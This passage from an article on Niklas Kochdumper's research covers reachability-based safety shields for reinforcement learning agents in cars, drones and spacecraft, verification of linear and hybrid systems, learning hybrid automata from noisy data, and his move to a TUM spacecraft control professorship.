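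With several obstacles and many time steps, the shield has to satisfy one such either-or condition for every contact between the reachable set and an obstacle. Choices such as passing an obstacle on the left or right become variables that can only be 0 or 1.

### Tests of the shield

The largest test used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of problems for self-driving cars. Without the shield, the trained agent collided in 10 scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With the shield, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 1,925. Computing a correction took 0.043 seconds on average. However, the agent was already fairly safe without the shield, and the shield relied on other vehicles obeying the traffic rules.

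The researchers also tested the shield on a real F1tenth car, a model racing car about half a metre long that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. They had trained the agent in simulation on similar but not identical courses. On the real course, the agent drove into an obstacle without the shield, but with the shield it steered around the obstacle and reached the goal. This shows the computation is fast enough for a small on-board computer, though a test on one course is little evidence of how often the shield would succeed elsewhere.

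One experiment compared the shield with penalties on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region, so following it closely conflicted with staying safe. An agent trained with the shield finished learning after about 400,000 steps and never entered the region, even during training. An agent trained with penalties needed 2 million steps and still entered the region afterwards. In principle, the shield would therefore also allow training on a real machine.

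In the last test, an agent from an earlier study flew a quadrotor through 100 simulated tunnels full of obstacles. The new shield changed the commanded speed by 1.13 metres per second on average, a modest improvement over the 1.22 of the earlier study's shield. The agent was so unsafe that both shields had to intervene at 5,078 of 5,760 time steps.

### Limits of the shield

The basic shield guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon, which was 0.8 seconds in the traffic scenarios. An action can be safe for that long and still lead to a state with no safe way to continue. Kochdumper and colleagues proposed either letting a separate fail-safe planner take over when the shield finds no safe action, or having the shield accept only plans that end with the system stopped in a safe state.

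Finding the nearest safe action is also NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The authors replied that simplified versions were fast enough in their tests. The shield can replace the curved constraints with flat ones, merge similar constraints and compute reachable sets in advance. Because the computation still takes some time, the shield can reserve a fixed period for it and start from all states the system might reach by then. If the computation does not finish in that period, the system follows the previous safe plan or carries out an emergency manoeuvre.

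These simplifications make a third problem worse. The shield relies on outer-approximations, so it can reject safe actions and may find no action to permit even when a safe one exists. The authors pointed out that smaller time steps, smaller sets and more flexible control laws can make these errors as small as desired. But all of these take more computation, and a controller that must respond in a fraction of a second has little time for it. Computing sets in advance has limited benefit, because the number of sets to store can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

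Above all, as in the circuit work, the proof holds only if the model and the disturbance bounds are correct. For the model car, the researchers derived the bounds from recorded drives. A slippery floor or a worn tyre could make the car behave in ways not seen in those drives, and the shield would then approve actions based on a wrong prediction.

### Automatic verification and Koopman models

Alongside his work on AI, Kochdumper continued to develop verifiers that work without expert tuning. The verifier for linear systems that he developed with Wetzlinger, Bak and Althoff tunes itself to keep the computed set within a given distance of the true one. Shrinking the computed set by that distance yields an inner-approximation of the true set. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, the verifier solved a heat-flow problem with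 1,000 state variables in 59 seconds, while tools tuned by experts needed between 9 and 160 seconds. Checking a planned drive among six other vehicles took 64 seconds, which is too slow for decisions on the road. The method also cannot disprove safety when some state variables have no uncertainty, because the inner-approximation is then empty.

Kochdumper and Bak then extended automatic verification to requirements about timing and order, such as "reach the crossing within five seconds and stay below the speed limit until then", which engineers write in signal temporal logic. The method in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) records which starting states and disturbances satisfy each part of the formula. It handled systems with up to 1,000 state variables. When a system fails a requirement, the method returns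 a run that shows the violation. It always finishes with the correct answer if the problem is decidable, but it does not resolve the doubt Kochdumper raised in his thesis about whether every such problem is decidable.

Both verifiers need a linear model, but most real systems are nonlinear. Koopman models describe nonlinear systems with linear equations by adding variables. In the system $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + x_1^2$, the square makes the second equation nonlinear. Adding $z = x_1^2$ as a third variable gives $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + z$ and $\dot{z} = -2z$, so all three equations are linear. Few systems can be converted exactly like this, so the larger linear model is usually an approximation learned from measurements. Kochdumper helped develop AutoKoopman, an open-source Python toolbox that automates this learning. He also worked on a method that adds enough uncertainty to a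 Koopman model to account for every measurement, as he had done for circuits in Munich.

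## Paris, Ingolstadt and the Munich professorship, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Kochdumper moved to Paris to work with Eugene Asarin at IRIF, Université Paris Cité's institute for theoretical computer science. He continued to work on learning models from measurements, but turned from the Koopman models of his time at Stony Brook, which describe a system with a single set of equations, to systems that switch between several sets of equations.

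### Learning a switching system from noisy data

Verifying a machine requires a model of it, and Kochdumper described writing one by hand as often slow and cumbersome. For a hybrid system, the model is a hybrid automaton, which lists the modes with their equations, switching conditions and jumps. An algorithm that learns such a model for a thermostat receives only a series of temperature readings and has to work out how many modes there are, which readings belong to which mode, what equation each mode follows and where the switches occur.

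Yu, Ma and colleagues explain in *Derivative-Agnostic Inference of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (2025) that many earlier methods look for sudden changes in the slope of the measured curve and then group stretches of similar shape. The user has to set thresholds for both steps, and noise makes the slopes unreliable. If a sensor reads a room's temperature every 0.1 seconds with an error of up to 0.05 degrees, the slope between two neighbouring readings can be wrong by 1 degree per second, which is far faster than a heater could warm the room.

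In *Robust Identification of Hybrid Automata from Noisy Data* (2025), Kochdumper, Foughali and colleagues proposed a method for noisy measurements. It first fits equations to small local sets of readings and groups the readings whose equations match. An equation with too much freedom would fit the noise, so the method automatically adapts each equation's rank, roughly the number of independent components it can use.

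In the second step, a decision tree divides the state space into regions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 20 degrees. The algorithm chooses questions that separate the groups from the first step as cleanly as possible. The usual measure of how mixed a region still is, the Gini impurity, is

$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ among the readings in the region. It is 0 if all readings belong to one group and 0.5 if two groups have equal shares.

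This measure fails even for a thermostat. Suppose the heater turns on at 18 degrees and off at 22, and the room warms and cools at the same steady rate. Every region between these limits then contains as many heating readings as cooling ones, so $G$ is 0.5 everywhere, and splitting the readings by temperature cannot lower it. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore developed a variant of the measure for systems in which different equations can apply in the same region. The third step converts the finished tree into a hybrid automaton.

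They tested the method on 19 benchmarks and reported that it could handle both measurement noise (errors in the readings) and process noise (random disturbances of the system). They also found that it needed little tuning and worked well on clean data.

### How the method compares

Yu and colleagues tested the method against Dainarx, their own program, which predicts each reading from the previous ones. Dainarx came closer to the true, noise-free behaviour on eight of 14 noisy systems, and Kochdumper's method came closer on the other six. The table shows some of the results, with the error measured as the average distance between the predicted and true states.

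| System | Modes | Error, Kochdumper's method | Error, Dainarx | Time, Kochdumper's method | Time, Dainarx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 13 s | 1.0 s |
| Buck converter (a voltage regulator) | 3 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 41 s | 1.2 s |
| Lander | 2 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 39 s | 1.3 s |
| Water tanks | 8 | 0.109 | 0.057 | 245 s | 3.3 s |
| Jumping robot dog | 2 | 0.498 | 0.058 | 21 s | 1.6 s |
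| Spacecraft | 2 | 0.046 | 0.001 | 44 s | 1.8 s |

The two methods are therefore about equally accurate on noisy data, but Kochdumper's took between 4 and 75 times as long. Part of the difference in speed may come from the software, since his method runs in MATLAB and Dainarx in Python.

The comparison also did not test his method on data recorded at irregular intervals, which it was built to handle. Six of the systems came from the Paris paper, but Yu and colleagues generated new data for them because the original readings were irregularly spaced and Dainarx assumes regular spacing. Dainarx also needs some tuning when the data are noisy, and for nonlinear systems the user has to suggest which kinds of nonlinear term might occur.

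On clean data, Kochdumper's method did worse than its developers' own tests had suggested. Yu and colleagues tested it and Dainarx on 27 systems, and Dainarx was more accurate on all 25 for which both produced a model. On one heating system, the average error of Kochdumper's method was 20.4, compared with 0.0005 for Dainarx. His method still worked on more of the 19 linear systems than two older programs, failing on two while LearnHA failed on six and FaMoS on seven.

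A learned automaton can have a small average error and still be unsuitable for a safety proof, because it may switch slightly too late or lack a mode that never occurred in the data. According to Yu and colleagues, strong guarantees for learned automata exist only for a very restricted class, in which every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. A proof about a real machine would therefore need uncertainty added to the model, as in Kochdumper's work on circuits and Koopman models. Those methods were for linear equations, but the Paris method can also learn nonlinear ones.

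Kochdumper returned to this problem with Hsieh and colleagues in *Evaluating Hybrid Automata Learning Tools Based on Their Success in Formal Verification* (2026), judging learning programs by whether their models are useful for proofs. His co-authors included developers of competing programs such as LearnHA.

### Ingolstadt and the return to Munich

In March 2025 Kochdumper became a junior professor at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, a university of applied sciences north of Munich. The university lists him as Professor of Electrical Engineering and Automation Technology and includes AI verification and autonomous driving among his research subjects.

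He stayed for about a year. TUM dates his appointment as assistant professor to February 2026 in his official profile and to 1 March 2026 in the interview. In that interview, Kochdumper said the professorship brings him full circle, since he now works on spaceflight and is back at his old university.

The new Professorship of Spacecraft Control is at TUM's campus in Ottobrunn, near Munich. Its space subjects are automated docking, in-orbit servicing (for example, repairing or refuelling satellites) and active debris removal, in which a spacecraft catches a dead satellite or rocket part and takes it out of orbit. All three require a spacecraft to approach another object closely without a dangerous collision. Kochdumper had already verified a docking manoeuvre in his doctoral thesis.

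One of the group's first projects is a doctoral position on safe reinforcement learning, which TUM advertised in March 2026 with a deadline of 1 May. TUM's *PhD Position in Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Systems* (2026) cites communication delays, uncertain surroundings and complex missions as reasons why spacecraft must increasingly make decisions autonomously. A radio signal from Mars, for instance, takes at least three minutes to reach Earth, so nobody on the ground can steer a landing there.

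The doctoral researcher is to train agents for docking, planetary landing and debris removal in detailed simulations, and to build a safety shield into both the training and the agents' later use. The researcher is also to help develop a test facility and run laboratory experiments there. The position is fully funded for an initial two years and may be extended to six.

In TUM's German advertisement, *Sicheres Reinforcement Learning für Autonome Raumfahrtsysteme*, the shield is meant to guarantee safety at all times without restricting what the agent can gain by learning. The English version has a weaker goal, which is that the shield still allows such gains. This is more realistic, because a shield based on outer-approximations sometimes rejects safe actions, and one of those may be the most efficient.

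### Kochdumper's case for safety filters

In the TUM interview, Kochdumper said he wants to use AI in spaceflight because studies have shown reinforcement learning saving resources such as fuel, for example when collecting space debris. But it is often unclear what an AI system has learned, and a bad decision in space can have serious consequences. His solution is the safety shield, also called a safety filter.

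He had made a similar argument on his Paris research page, where he wrote that people often have no idea exactly what a neural network has learned. He also suspected that the lack of safety guarantees was one of the main reasons self-driving cars were not yet widely used. He does not comment on language models, the risk of human extinction from AI, or AI regulation in either the interview or the research page.

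Research from another group supports his view that training alone is not enough to guarantee safety. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained an agent to turn a spacecraft without pointing it into a forbidden zone, as when a telescope must not face the Sun. They used rewards to discourage the agent from entering the zone. Many simulations under varying conditions showed that these rewards could not guarantee safety, so they added a filter to the trained agent.

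Their filter works differently from Kochdumper's. It uses a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the forbidden zone. In a common form, the filter allows only actions for which

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Suppose $h$ is the angle between the telescope and the edge of the zone, the controller sets the turning speed directly, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second. At 10 degrees from the edge, the telescope may turn towards it at up to 5 degrees per second, at 2 degrees only at 1 degree per second, and at the edge not at all. This check is much quicker than computing reachable sets. However, someone first has to find a function $h$ that always leaves the spacecraft at least one permitted action, which can be difficult when its thrusters are weak.

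Both kinds of filter check an action without using information about how the network chose it. Kochdumper's concern about opaque networks therefore matters much less for safety once a filter is in place. The mission still depends on a well-trained network, because a filter can keep a badly trained agent from crashing but cannot make it dock.

A filter needs a precise definition of "unsafe". In docking, the two spacecraft are supposed to touch, so the definition must specify the speed, angle and place at which contact becomes a collision. It must also include dangers that develop slowly. For example, an agent could avoid every collision but use so much fuel that the spacecraft can't return, and the filter will allow each manoeuvre if the engineers have not set a fuel limit.

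The filter also needs a reliable model, and Kochdumper called the gap between models and real systems a huge problem for formal verification. The problem is easier in some ways in spaceflight, because the laws of orbital motion are well known and a spacecraft near its target meets far less traffic than a car in a city. But a dead satellite may be tumbling, and engineers may not know its exact mass or whether parts have broken off. They can't record test runs with it in advance, as the Stony Brook researchers did with their model car. They also need reliable bounds on the errors of the cameras that measure its position.

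Wider bounds make the guarantee more credible but allow the agent fewer actions. The spacecraft may have to take a longer path around the target and lose some of the fuel savings that were the reason for using AI. To support Kochdumper's argument fully, experiments would have to show that an agent with a filter still uses less fuel than a conventional controller with the same safety margins.

The filter also needs a safe fallback for when it finds no permitted action. A car can brake to a stop, but a spacecraft in orbit keeps moving, so its fallback might be to drift past the target with its engines off. The filter would have to check that this path stays clear for long enough.

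### Published code and the repeatability awards

In the interview, Kochdumper said he hoped for more reproducible research, because results become harder for others to retrace and confirm as AI methods grow more complex. He wants researchers to publish their code and scripts with their papers. Many conferences already require authors to submit code, and some give reproducible results a special label. He could imagine making such requirements more binding.

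Kochdumper's work won the Best Repeatability Evaluation Award of HSCC, a leading conference on hybrid systems, in 2020, 2021 and 2025. The 2025 award went to the Paris paper on noisy data, according to HSCC's *Best RE Award*. The earlier awards probably went to a reachability algorithm for hybrid systems (2020) and to AROC, a toolbox for designing safe controllers (2021), since these are the papers he lists from those two conferences.

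A paper is eligible for the award if its authors submit a repeatability package, the material others need to repeat the experiments. The chair of the evaluation committee draws up a shortlist from the reviews, and the committee chooses the best package. The 2025 shortlist had two papers. The prize is 500 US dollars.

The award recognises how well others can repeat the experiments, so it does not mean the method is better than its competitors. Yu and colleagues needed new tests to find the method's weaknesses on clean data, and they could run these tests themselves because they had a working implementation.
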